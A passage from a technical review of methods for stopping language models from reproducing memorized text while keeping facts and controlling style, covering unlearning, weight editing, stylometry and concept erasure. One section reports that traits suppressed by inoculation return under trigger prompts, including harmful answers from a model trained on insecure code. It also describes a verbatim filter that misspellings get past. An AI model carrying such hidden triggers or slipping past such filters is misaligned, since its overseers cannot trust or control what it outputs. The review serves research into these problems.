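The method relies on a difference in how long learning lasts. Many sequences teach the same grammar and general knowledge, so training keeps reinforcing these in the shared neurons. The exact words of one story are useful only for that story, and training on other stories partly overwrites them. A story's sinks are switched off during most other stories, which protects the wording they have learned. That wording therefore builds up in the sinks, and the shared neurons relearn less of it each time the story appears.

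Ghosal and colleagues trained a small model on 100 children's stories repeated 128 times and 20,000 others that appeared once. Ordinary training brought the loss on the repeated stories close to zero, which means the model had memorized them. With the sinks switched off, the loss on those stories was about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorized them, and the loss on new stories was about as low as after ordinary training. In larger tests, with models of up to 1.7 billion parameters trained mostly on web text, switching off the sinks closed at least half the gap in loss between repeated and unseen stories. The model also predicted new stories at least as well as one trained on deduplicated data, so it had kept the general benefits of repetition.

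The researchers first tried a stricter division, in which repeated sequences could update only a fixed set of memorization neurons and all other text could update only the general neurons. The general neurons therefore learned nothing from the repeated stories, which made the model worse at predicting new ones. Switching off the memorization neurons made it worse still. The rule restricted only the updates, so the memorization neurons had been active on every text, and the general neurons had learned to rely on their output. Each sink, by contrast, is off most of the time, which makes it much harder for the rest of the network to depend on it.

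The method's reliance on identifiers is a practical weakness. It tolerated errors in 10% of them but worked much less well when half were wrong, and altered copies of a passage would need the same identifier as the original. The tests measured only loss, so they don't show which facts survive.

Like deduplication, memorization sinks probably do little about style, because a writer's habits recur across passages and training reinforces them in the shared neurons. Ghosal and colleagues suggest using identifiers for whole domains or topics, and a developer could also use one for each author. Each author's sinks might store the author's style, but they would also store any facts that appear only in that author's work. To keep those facts, the developer would have to teach them to the model again from rewritten versions with other identifiers.

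### How a confined style returns

A style tied to a prompt is still in the model. After stratified inoculation, the French-speaking model scored 4.7 for capitals by default but 90.6 when Dymkiewicz and colleagues gave it the exact training instruction. When Africa and Holmes put their deleted token back, the reckless advice returned. Even a prompt that asks for the opposite can bring a trait back. After Tan and colleagues inoculated a model against emergent misalignment while training it on insecure code, the prompt "You write secure code" still produced some harmful answers. Telling the model trained with the quarantine token that it was in "simulation mode", without including the token, raised its rate of risky advice from 21% to 43%.

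*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found similar hidden triggers after inoculation prompting and two other treatments, and warns that the triggers are hard to predict. A standard test of default style could easily miss them.

Inoculation prompting is unlikely to remove the ability to imitate an author, since it works best when the model can already do so on request. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried to weaken the trait that a model shows under the training instruction by including examples without the trait after that instruction. When half of the examples lacked the trait, it fell by roughly half.

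Deleting the part of the model that learned an unwanted trait can remove more of that trait, but may also remove the wanted one. Africa and Holmes compared their token with GRAFT, a method that sends updates from marked examples into separate weights and then deletes those weights. Models trained with GRAFT usually gave less of the reckless advice, but on sports questions Gemma gave the wanted historical background in only 13% of answers, compared with 89% with the token. Even a perfect deletion would remove only what the model learned from the marked texts, so a user could still paste a few pages of the builder's prose into a prompt and ask for more like it.

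## Removing wording and style after training

The methods described so far change the data or the training, so developers have to plan ahead. Many developers instead have a finished model that learned a text through ordinary training, and now need to stop it from reproducing that text. They can train the model further to forget the text or edit its weights directly. Both approaches can stop most verbatim recitation, but they often remove facts as well, and there is little good evidence about how they affect style.

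### Making a text less probable

Unlearning is further training that tries to remove the influence of particular texts. The developer chooses a forget set, whose influence should go, and a retain set, whose influence should stay. The training objective has a term for each:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much forgetting counts relative to retention. The retain term is usually either the ordinary next-token loss on the retain set or a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on that set.

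The simplest forget term is gradient ascent, which reverses the sign of the ordinary loss on the forget set $F$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim F}\, \log P(x;\, \theta)$$

Lowering this value makes the texts in $F$ less probable. The value has no lower limit because log-probabilities have none, so training keeps lowering it long after the model has stopped reciting the texts. This damages other abilities that depend on the same weights.

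Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, limits the damage by comparing the model with its original weights $\theta_0$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim F}\, \log \sigma\big(-\beta \log r(x)\big), \qquad r(x) = \frac{P(x;\, \theta)}{P(x;\, \theta_0)}$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta$ is a constant that the developer chooses. This loss cannot fall below zero. Differentiating it shows that NPO pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent on each text, but multiplies the push by

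$$w(x) = \frac{2\, r(x)^{\beta}}{1 + r(x)^{\beta}}$$

At the start $r(x)$ is 1, so $w(x)$ is 1 and the two methods are equivalent. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has lowered the log-probability of each token in a 50-token passage by one, then $r(x)$ is $e^{-50}$ and $w(x)$ is about 0.013, so the push has almost stopped.

Like the ordinary loss, neither formula distinguishes wording from content, so unlearning the bridge-builder's passage makes "1911" less probable along with "flatterers".

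### The usual goal removes facts too

Researchers usually want an unlearned model to match one retrained from scratch without the forget set. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that the field calls such retraining its "gold standard". This goal is sensible when someone wants a company to delete their personal data, but wrong for a developer who wants to keep a text's facts. If the builder of Vessey Bridge was the only person who recorded when it went up, a model retrained without the builder's writing would not know the date, so perfect unlearning would remove it.

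A model that meets the same goal may still be able to write in the style. Bogen and colleagues point out that an image generator trained without any copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still produce something that looks like him, because models generalize beyond their data. Similarly, a language model that never saw the builder's prose might still imitate it from a description.

### Separate scores for wording and facts

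MUSE, a benchmark for unlearning, separately measures how much of a text's wording and how many of its facts a model remembers. It has two collections, one of news and one based on the Harry Potter novels. The wording test gives the model the opening of a passage and scores how closely its continuation matches the original. The fact test uses questions drawn from the same passages. Further questions test what the model remembers of the retain set, which for the novels comes from a fan encyclopedia.

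Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on models with 7 billion parameters in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*. In the results below, every unlearning method also penalized changes to the model's original predictions on the retain set.

| Model | Books: wording | Books: facts | Books: retain-set facts | News: wording | News: facts | News: retain-set facts |
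|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything | 99.7 | 47.1 | 69.1 | 57.9 | 64.4 | 55.5 |
| Trained without the forget set | 14.4 | 30.3 | 68.7 | 20.2 | 32.8 | 56.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 54.4 | 36.7 | 61.4 | 33.0 | 56.2 | 49.3 |
| SimNPO | 13.1 | 46.9 | 68.1 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 52.0 |
| Attention smoothing | 5.3 | 28.6 | 62.5 | 8.8 | 46.8 | 52.2 |

The second row shows the usual goal, a model that never trained on the forget set. This model scores about a third lower on facts from the novels and about half as high on facts from the news. Gradient ascent is much worse, since it leaves a model that can answer almost nothing.

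SimNPO, a variant of NPO that drops the comparison with the original model, reduced verbatim recall of the novels below that of a model that had never trained on them, and the score for facts hardly changed. Zare Zade and colleagues call this incomplete unlearning, which is correct by the benchmark's standard, but it is close to ideal for someone who wants the facts without the wording. On news, SimNPO removed only about a quarter of the verbatim score, so a developer could not count on it. An attacker could also still detect that the model had trained on the novels.

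Zare Zade and colleagues propose a method called attention smoothing. When a language model predicts a token, its attention layers give each earlier token a weight. The researchers make a copy of the model in which these weights are more even, so that the copy relies less on any particular earlier token. They then train the original model to match the copy's predictions on the forget set. In a test on invented authors, smoothing made words that carried facts much less probable, but had far less effect on grammatical words such as "is" and "the". Smoothing three fairly early layers worked nearly as well as smoothing all of them, which fits the earlier finding that flexible knowledge depends on the lowest third of a network.

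Zare Zade and colleagues wanted this pattern because it erases facts and leaves sentences fluent. A developer who wants to remove a style may need the reverse. The study did not measure style, but programs that recognize authors depend heavily on grammatical words, so a method that spares those words could plausibly remove the builder's dates and keep some of the builder's style.

### Takedowns that should keep the facts

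CoTaEval, an older benchmark, explicitly requires models to retain facts from the texts they stop reproducing. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* for cases in which a copyright owner asks a developer to stop a model from reproducing certain texts. (This is not the Wei who worked on Hubble.) Since nobody owns facts, a model that can no longer recite a news article should still be able to answer questions about it.

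In one study, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on CNN articles, then applied several takedown methods and scored the model's answers by their overlap with the correct ones. Before takedown, the model scored 40.5 on questions about the articles it was supposed to stop reproducing. After four kinds of unlearning, which included gradient ascent but not negative preference optimization (NPO), it scored between 16.9 and 28.3.

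This is only weak evidence that wording and facts are hard to separate, because the unlearned models also did worse on articles that nobody had asked to remove. Their scores on those articles fell from 40.6 to between 15.9 and 25.8, and their scores for general conversation fell too. Much of the loss therefore reflects general damage to the models.

Some other methods leave the weights unchanged and intervene as the model writes. One filter rejects any token that would complete a run of words from a blocked text. It preserved most of the facts, with a score of 36.2, but the model often got past it by misspelling a word or adding a space. Another method finds the relevant blocked text and makes the model avoid the tokens that text makes more likely. When it retrieved the right article, the score for facts fell to 5.7, because an article makes both its facts and its phrases more likely, and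 avoiding those tokens removes both.

### Training a model to prefer the paraphrase

A paraphrase offers a way to tell a model which parts of a text to avoid. In *Paraphrase Preference Optimization*, or ParaPO, the model compares a passage it has memorized with a version that says the same thing in other words. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, describe the steps:

1. Take a million web documents, give the model the first 64 tokens of each, and see how closely it reproduces the next 32.
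2. Keep the 16,000 passages that it reproduces best.
3. Have a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, paraphrase each one.
4. Train the model to raise the probability of each paraphrase $y$ relative to its original $x$.

The last step uses direct preference optimization, a common method for training models on pairs of better and worse answers. With $r$ defined as before, the loss for one pair is

$$\ell(x, y) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log r(y) - \beta \log r(x)\big)$$

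Removing the term for $y$ gives NPO's loss, apart from a constant factor. That term might also protect the facts. If the original reads "Vessey Bridge went up in 1911" and the paraphrase reads "Vessey Bridge dates from 1911", training lowers the probability of the date in the original and raises it in the paraphrase. These two effects should partly cancel, while nothing offsets the drop in the probability of "went up". NPO doesn't train on a paraphrase, so it has nothing to offset the drop for the date either.

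Chen and colleagues compared ParaPO with other methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The first two columns below give the percentage of passages for which the model reproduced at least about half of the continuation. The third gives the percentage of 11-word runs in the model's creative writing that also occur in a large collection of web text and books. For the quotation test, they asked the model for the openings of well-known books and poems. The last column gives scores on a general knowledge exam.

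| Training | Web passages | Book passages | Creative writing | Quotations recalled | Knowledge exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 26.5 | 64.0 |
| NPO on the book passages | 28.3 | 0.0 | 17.7 | 17.0 | 64.0 |
| Ordinary training on paraphrases | 31.9 | 11.8 | 17.8 | 20.0 | 63.9 |
| ParaPO on random passages | 24.4 | 12.6 | 15.2 | 15.5 | 63.7 |
| ParaPO on memorized passages | 21.6 | 1.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 | 61.2 |

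NPO stopped the model from reciting the books in its forget set but had little effect elsewhere. ParaPO reduced copying even from books it had not used in training, so the model must have learned a more general tendency to avoid memorized text. Training only on the paraphrases reduced copying much less. A model that has already learned a passage needs training against the original wording as well as training on the paraphrase.

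ParaPO also suppressed useful quotation. After the training, the model could recall almost none of the famous openings, and its scores for mathematics and reasoning fell by 3.5 to 4.5 points. Chen and colleagues largely preserved quotation in Tulu 3 8B, a chatbot based on the same model. During training they added an instruction that either permitted or forbade copying, and they trained the chatbot to prefer the copied text when copying was permitted. They also mixed in general examples of good and bad answers. The chatbot then recalled 27.5% of quotations when copying was permitted, compared with 28.0% before the training. When copying was forbidden, it reproduced 7.6% of the web passages, down from 19.9%.

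The chatbot could recite quotations on request only if it still had them. Bogen and colleagues distinguish between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's output, and suppressed text may remain in the weights.

ParaPO probably changes style less than wording. In the original model's stories, 99.0% of five-word runs also appeared in the web and book collection, and ParaPO lowered this only to 98.4%. The share of 11-word runs fell from 17.3% to 14.0%. Chen and colleagues suspect the model stops reproducing a memorized passage only after copying a fair amount of it. They also say the method does not directly target characters, events or stylistic patterns. The preferred versions all come from one rewriter, so the model may pick up that rewriter's writing habits. The knowledge exam covers general subjects, so it doesn't show whether the model retained the facts in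 the passages used for training.

### Testing style after unlearning

Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, measured style directly before and after NPO. They had language models translate passages from works by 11 Dutch authors from before 1900 into modern Dutch and English, which produced about 500 examples. Each example paired a passage of 200 to 800 tokens with a request for the scene it contained. The requests named characters or events and asked for the style of the author or work.

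They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the English examples and another on the Dutch ones. They then used NPO to unlearn about 130 of the examples, including everything by some authors and single books by others, while trying to preserve the remaining 350.

To score the results, they built PSALM, a set of ten evaluators. Each uses another model, GPT-5-nano, to compare an output with the original passage. Six evaluators measure similarity in writing style, narrative voice, characters, plot, sequence of scenes and fictional world. The other four check for features that matter to copyright exceptions: parody, pastiche, quotation and stock elements of a genre. For each evaluator, GPT-5-nano considers several aspects, then gives one of five scores, from 0 (clearly different) to 1 (nearly identical). For writing style, the aspects are vocabulary, sentence structure, rhythm, rhetorical patterns,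 paragraph organization and tone.

These are the results on the passages chosen for unlearning. The first row averages three measures of shared wording, the second covers writing style and narrative voice, and the third covers characters, plot, scenes and world.

| Similarity to the original | Before fine-tuning (English, Dutch) | After fine-tuning (English, Dutch) | After NPO (both languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
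| Wording | 0.05, 0.04 | 1.00, 0.97 | about 0.11–0.13 |
| Style | 0.18, 0.08 | 1.00, 0.97 | about 0.25–0.35 |
| Story content | 0.21, 0.04 | 0.99, 0.95 | about 0.15–0.35 |

Exact matches fell to zero after NPO, but the style scores stayed somewhat above where they had started. Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that stylistic memorization is distinct from verbatim memorization and leaves traces after unlearning.

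The experiment is weak evidence for this conclusion, because the fine-tuned models had mostly memorized the passages. In English, every measure of wording was at or near its maximum. A copied passage keeps its style, voice, characters and plot, so copying alone could explain the rise in the style score. To show that the models had learned an author's style, the researchers would have needed examples of the models using that style in text the author did not write.

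It is also uncertain whether the small amount of style measured after NPO is left over from training. Before any fine-tuning, the English model scored 0.30 for style on the passages that the researchers planned to retain, and the Dutch model scored 0.23, so a score of about 0.3 can arise without training on the passages. The paper is inconsistent about whether the original models received the same detailed prompts as the later ones. If their prompts were vaguer, some of the difference in scores comes from the prompts and not the training. An equivalence test does not settle the matter, because it compares the unlearned models with the fine-tuned ones, although the paper describes it as a comparison with the originals.

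Shared wording fell further than story content, by 0.16 in English and 0.21 in Dutch. But the scales are not equivalent, because two unrelated stories will rarely share a long run of words, while a judge can easily find something similar in how they are told. No one checked the judge against human readers either. Its score was within 0.2 of the intended one in 237 of 250 trials, but Scharrenberg and Sun designed the test pairs themselves.

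The style and content scores fell by about the same amount, so NPO did not appear to remove one and keep the other. The content scores measure only whether a new scene resembles the old one. The study included no questions about the books, so it does not show how many facts the models retained.

On the passages meant to be kept, exact matches fell to about half, but the average score for writing style stayed above 0.8. The outputs still scored between 0.77 and 0.88 on measures that accept partial matches, and many were close copies with a few changes. So the model probably did not lose the wording and keep only the style.

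### Editing out rarely used weights

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) remove memorized text without a forget set or further training. They use curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a particular direction, meaning a pattern of small changes to many weights at once.

A memorized passage has high curvature in some directions, because a slight change along them ruins the recitation. But different passages depend on different directions. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one text in 10,000 and zero for the rest, so its average is 0.01. Another direction, which helps with grammar, has a curvature of 1 for every text, so its average is 1. Directions that matter for only a few passages therefore have low average curvature over a large sample. Memorization sinks also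 use the difference between what many texts share and what is specific to one, but they do so during training.

Calculating the curvature of every direction would be far too expensive, so Merullo and colleagues approximate it for each weight matrix $W$. They run about 20 million tokens through the model and record the activations $a$ that enter the matrix and the gradients $g$ at its output, which show how changes there would affect the loss. From these they compute two averages:

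$$A = \mathbb{E}[a a^{\top}], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[g g^{\top}]$$

The eigenvectors $v_j$ of $A$, with eigenvalues $\mu_j$, are the main patterns in the matrix's input. The eigenvectors $u_i$ of $G$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, are the main patterns in how its output affects the loss. Each pair of patterns defines a direction in the weights whose curvature is roughly $\lambda_i \mu_j$. The edit ranks the pairs by this product, keeps the highest until they account for 60% of the total, and rebuilds the matrix from those alone:

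$$W' = \sum_{(i,j) \in S} (u_i^{\top} W v_j)\; u_i v_j^{\top}$$

where $S$ is the set of pairs it keeps. In OLMo 2 7B, the researchers edited two matrices in each of three late layers. They needed examples of memorized text to choose those layers, but not to decide which directions to remove.

The edit reduced the share of memorized web passages that the model recited word for word from 99.9% to 3.4%, and the share of historical quotations from 99.9% to 16.1%. An existing method, which uses memorized examples to learn which weights to switch off, did nearly as well on web passages, at 6.0%, but the model still recited 60.0% of the quotations. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8.

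Its effects on other abilities varied widely:

| Ability | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source in view | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The edited model could still use facts in its context, but had lost some of those stored in its weights. In one arithmetic problem, it wrote out exactly the same reasoning as the original model, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its score on a hard mathematics exam fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%. The edit seems to have damaged exact calculation and recall rather than reasoning in general.

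### Do wording and rare facts share storage?

Merullo and colleagues found that the edit did the most harm to facts that are probably rare in the training data. Accuracy on the largest cities of countries barely changed, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78% relative to the original model. Their account predicts this, because if a fact helps with only a few texts, the weights that hold it will have low average curvature, like the weights behind a memorized passage. Arithmetic and trivia questions also produced activations more similar to those for memorized text than reasoning questions did.

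This is good evidence that wording and rare facts depend on similar kinds of weights, but not that they depend on the same ones. The edit removed nearly all recitation but lowered the overall score for facts by at most about a quarter, so much of what the model knew did not depend on the deleted directions. Similarly, SimNPO removed most of the wording of the Harry Potter novels without lowering the score for facts. Merullo and colleagues also caution that rarely used directions may contain precise mechanisms for tasks like arithmetic, as well as memorized answers.

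Removing a text's wording would presumably do more harm to the facts if the model was trained on only one version of the text, as in the biography experiments, because it may have tied the facts to the surrounding words. This is likely with a company's manual, which may be the only source for its facts and may state each of them only once. As with memorization sinks, the developer could teach the facts again from rewritten versions, though the new training might also bring back some of the wording.

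Merullo and colleagues did not measure style, but their account suggests that a style shared by thousands of writers, such as academic prose, should use high-curvature directions and survive the edit. Learning one novelist's peculiar habits helps a model predict only that novelist's books, so those habits may depend on the same kind of rarely used weights as memorized passages and obscure facts. The edit might then weaken both the novelist's style and the model's recall of facts that only the novelist recorded.

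## Measuring style apart from content

To tell whether an edit weakened a novelist's style or only the model's recall of the novels, researchers need a style score that ignores subject matter, and no existing method does so completely. Writers return to the same subjects as reliably as they repeat their stylistic habits, so a program that recognizes the bridge-builder's writing may be responding to the commands and fragments or just to the word "beam".

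### Counting common words

The oldest methods count words that everyone uses on every subject. In 1963, Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used the frequencies of 70 function words, such as "the" and "of", to work out whether James Madison or Alexander Hamilton wrote twelve disputed essays in *The Federalist Papers*. Burrows's Delta, which John Burrows introduced in 2002, turns such counts into a single distance between two texts. *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026) puts the usual number of words at 50 to 500. If $f_i(D)$ is the frequency of word $i$ in text $D$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of that frequency over the whole collection, then

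$$z_i(D) = \frac{f_i(D) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad \Delta(A, B) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert z_i(A) - z_i(B) \rvert$$

The candidate with the lowest Delta is the probable author. *Automatic Authorship Attribution in the Work of Tirso de Molina* (2023) explains that z-scores keep very frequent words from dominating the total.

Suppose that someone finds an unsigned repair manual, which is in fact by the bridge-builder. The only other text by the builder is a memoir, and the other candidate is an engineer who also wrote a manual. The z-scores here are invented:

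| Word | Unsigned manual | Builder's memoir | Engineer's manual | Difference from builder | Difference from engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | -1.5 | -2.0 | -0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| and | -1.0 | -0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| of | -1.5 | -1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| you | 3.0 | -1.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 |

With the first three words, Delta is 0.50 for the builder and 1.33 for the engineer, so the method correctly picks the builder. Adding "you" changes the figures to 1.38 and 1.13, and the method wrongly picks the engineer. The word "you" reflects the kind of book more than the person who wrote it, because manuals address the reader and memoirs mostly don't.

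*Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (Suddaby and Ross, 2026) left out pronouns for this reason when it tested the theory that Percy Shelley wrote his wife's novel. *Frankenstein* fell among Mary Shelley's other novels when texts were compared by the 300 most frequent words. The study also dropped Percy's essays, which were so unlike his novels that including them made attribution less accurate, and gave his poetry a separate profile. Comparing a chatbot's answers with a novelist's chapters raises the same difficulty, since the two may differ simply because they are different kinds of writing. Even careful selection of features may not be enough. *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) cites a study which found that many features that should in theory be independent of topic vary with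 it.

### Learning a measure of style

Style embeddings replace the list of words with a neural network that turns each text into a vector. Most developers train the network contrastively. They take a text $a$, a second text $p$ by the same author and several texts $n$ by other people, and train the network to lower

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s(a,p)/\tau}}{e^{s(a,p)/\tau} + \sum_{n} e^{s(a,n)/\tau}}$$

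where $s$ is the similarity of two vectors and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss is small when the author's two texts are much closer to each other than to anyone else's.

But two texts by one author often share a subject as well as a style. If the builder's texts are both about bridges and the other text is about knitting, the network can tell the authors apart by subject alone. If the builder's two texts have a similarity of 0.8, the knitting text scores 0.3 and $\tau$ is 0.1, the loss is only 0.007, and the network has almost nothing left to learn. If the other text is also about bridges and scores 0.7, the loss is 0.31, and the network has to find some other difference. LUAR, the program that still recognized journalists after a model had rewritten their articles, was trained on Reddit posts without controlling for topic in this way.

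Developers have tried several ways to separate style from content. An embedding called CISR is trained on pairs of texts that one author wrote on different topics, and its contrasting texts are by other people discussing the same topic in the same conversation. StyleDistance is trained on synthetic texts in which a language model expresses nearly the same content with and without one of 40 style features. MSR hides some of the content words at random. As in the theorem about augmented pairs, the choice of pairs determines what counts as style, so an author's habit that is not among the 40 features may have little effect on StyleDistance's score.

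*STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compared 40 models on 96 datasets and found that none was best overall. The first column below scores how high each embedding ranks an author's other texts in a large pool. The second gives the percentage of trials in which the embedding picks the text with the matching style when another choice has the same topic but an unrelated style. The last two score how well the embedding distinguishes pairs of texts by the same author from pairs by different authors. In those two columns, a score of 50 is chance.

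| Embedding | Finding the author's other texts | Matching style despite a distractor | Same author, when topic helps | Same author, when topic gives no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR (CRUD version) | 77.6 | 10.6 | 86.6 | 61.2 |
| STAR | 67.0 | 14.1 | 88.4 | 58.3 |
| CISR | 45.9 | 32.3 | 79.4 | 65.6 |
| StyleDistance | 49.6 | 44.2 | 75.5 | 62.2 |

(StyleDistance had trained on two of the distractor datasets. Without the overlapping data, its lead over CISR shrinks to about 2 points.)

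LUAR is the best of these at finding authors, probably in part because it also picks up on topic. This is a drawback for a developer who wants a model to learn the builder's facts without the builder's style. If the training worked, the model would write about bridges in plain prose, and LUAR might still score that prose as close to the builder's because of the topic. CISR and StyleDistance are safer choices, but they are far from reliable when topic can't be used to identify the author.

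### Varying the overlap in content

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, measured how much a style classifier relies on content by controlling how much content the styles shared. They used English translations of the Bible, which put the same passages in different styles, and defined the overlap as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{I(C; S)}{H(S)}$$

Here $S$ is the translation and $C$ is the passage. $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about which translation a text comes from, and $I(C;S)$ is how much knowing the passage reduces that uncertainty. If two translations supply 100 passages each and 40 passages appear in both, $\alpha$ is 0.4.

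A classifier trained on two translations with no passages in common was 94.9% accurate when the test data also had no shared passages. When both translations in the test data covered the same passages, it scored 55.3%, barely better than guessing. A classifier trained on fully shared passages scored 86.7% on shared passages and 87.4% on separate ones. A researcher who tested each classifier only on data arranged like its training data would miss the first one's failure and rate it above the second.

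Liu and colleagues also checked how much information about content each classifier retained. They trained a simple linear model to use the classifier's internal representation of a passage in one translation to find the same passage in another. This worked more than 70% of the time for classifiers trained without overlap and less than 10% of the time for those trained with full overlap, which had gradually discarded content during training because it no longer helped them classify passages. The study covers one type of classifier and one book, so the exact figures won't carry over to novelists, whose books rarely share the same content.

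When parallel texts don't exist, a language model can supply something similar. Miralles-González and colleagues have a model rewrite each text $t$ as a neutral version $N(t)$. To compare two texts, they measure how well a second model predicts $t_2$ when it has the neutral version of $t_2$ and, as an example, both versions of $t_1$:

$$\text{score}(t_2 \mid t_1) = \log P\big(t_2 \mid N(t_2);\; t_1, N(t_1)\big)$$

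Since the model already has the content of $t_2$, the score depends mainly on whether the style of $t_1$ helps. The score is related to the likelihood ratio from the PubMed experiment. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this method chose the right author for 71% of the texts in one fiction dataset and 89% in another, compared with 57% and 76% for STAR. Topic can still affect the score, because an example on the same subject may help the model predict a detail that the neutral version leaves out.

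### Probes for authorship

All these methods score finished texts. To look inside the model instead, researchers can fit a linear probe to its activations $h$ on texts by the builder and by other people:

$$P(\text{builder} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

If the probe works on new texts, the activations contain something that distinguishes the builder. That may be subject matter, so the same precautions about topic apply. The model also may not have learned it from the builder's books, since any model that reads a passage full of short commands will have some trace of them in its activations.

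In *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026) probed three models trained to recognize who wrote an academic paper, and one general-purpose model that had never trained on authorship. Probes for features such as word length, punctuation and the frequency of "the" worked about equally well in all four. Yet one of the trained models put the right paper among its top 20 results 12% of the time, while another did so 49% of the time. Both had the information, but the second used it better by comparing passages token by token, whereas the first averaged its vectors for all the tokens in a passage before comparing. A probe that finds the builder's style in a finished model is therefore weak evidence that the model learned it in training, unless the probe does worse on the same model before training.

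Researchers have to intervene in a model to find out what it uses. Kulumba and colleagues ran a model on a passage by the wrong author, replaced the activations at one layer with those from a passage by the right author, and checked whether the model now ranked the passage correctly. This worked reliably from about layer 10 of 23 in the model that averaged, but only from about layer 16 in the one that compared tokens, a difference the probes had not shown.

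A model's answers can contradict a probe. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open models and their chatbot versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and often rated the human texts as more likely to be by AI. Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to one model's fine-tuning data. Its answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but on chat messages it tended to swap the two labels, making the same errors as a probe trained on news. Both the model and the probe had learned signs of AI writing that indicated human writing in chat messages.

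The newest chatbots give much better answers to such questions. Desai and colleagues asked them to judge separately who came up with the ideas in a text, including its organization, and who wrote the prose. Claude Fable 5.2 was right about the prose 94% of the time and about the ideas 97% of the time. When people had written up an AI's ideas in their own words, Claude identified the prose as human every time and the ideas as the AI's 98% of the time. This is promising evidence that a model can judge style apart from content, but telling people from AI systems is easier than telling one novelist from another.

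### Erasing what a probe finds

Deleting what a probe uses to detect a style does not prove that the style is gone, because the standard methods guarantee only that linear probes can't detect it. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) explains that linear erasure is perfect only when texts with and without the concept have the same average activations. *LEACE* (2023) provides a formula for making the averages equal. After that, no linear probe fitted to the same data can do better than one that makes the same prediction for every text.

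A nonlinear classifier may still identify the builder's texts when a linear probe can't. Suppose the activations consist of two numbers. Half of the builder's texts are at (1, 1) and half at (-1, -1), while other people's texts are split evenly between (1, -1) and (-1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so the best a linear probe can do is give every text a 50% chance of being the builder's. But multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for the builder's texts and -1 for everyone else's. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear, so they could use such a pattern.

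Blocking nonlinear classifiers is much harder. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) hid a concept from one kind of nonlinear classifier, but other kinds could still detect it. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) introduced a method meant to block nonlinear classifiers in general, and tracked how much useful information it removed as it erased a concept. The loss was smaller in more capable models, where the concepts were further apart to begin with.

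When style and subject go together, perfect erasure can remove all information about the author overall and still leave the author detectable among texts on one subject. Suppose the builder wrote most of the texts about bridges. If the activations still reveal that a text is about bridges, they make the builder a likelier author. For the activations to be uninformative about the author overall, something else in them must cancel this clue, and it must differ between the builder's bridge texts and other people's. A probe trained only on texts about bridges could then find that difference. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) proves a general version of this result, and also warns that erasure fitted to one set of texts may leave traces in new ones. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) therefore tests for leaks with separate probes within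 each class, as well as with a nonlinear probe.

In *EDITORS Know Your Style!*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) use similar geometry to remove content and keep style. They have a language model reduce each training passage to style-neutral statements, then train a low-rank adapter on those statements. They use the directions in the activations to which this adapter responds most strongly as an estimate of where the content is. They then train a second adapter on the original passages while removing those directions, as in concept ablation fine-tuning. This improved authorship attribution by up to 29% over the best existing method, and the model's imitations repeated less of the training text. They assume that style and content are only partly separate in the activations, and they remove only some of the content directions, so their results support only a partial separation.

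### Steering a model towards a style

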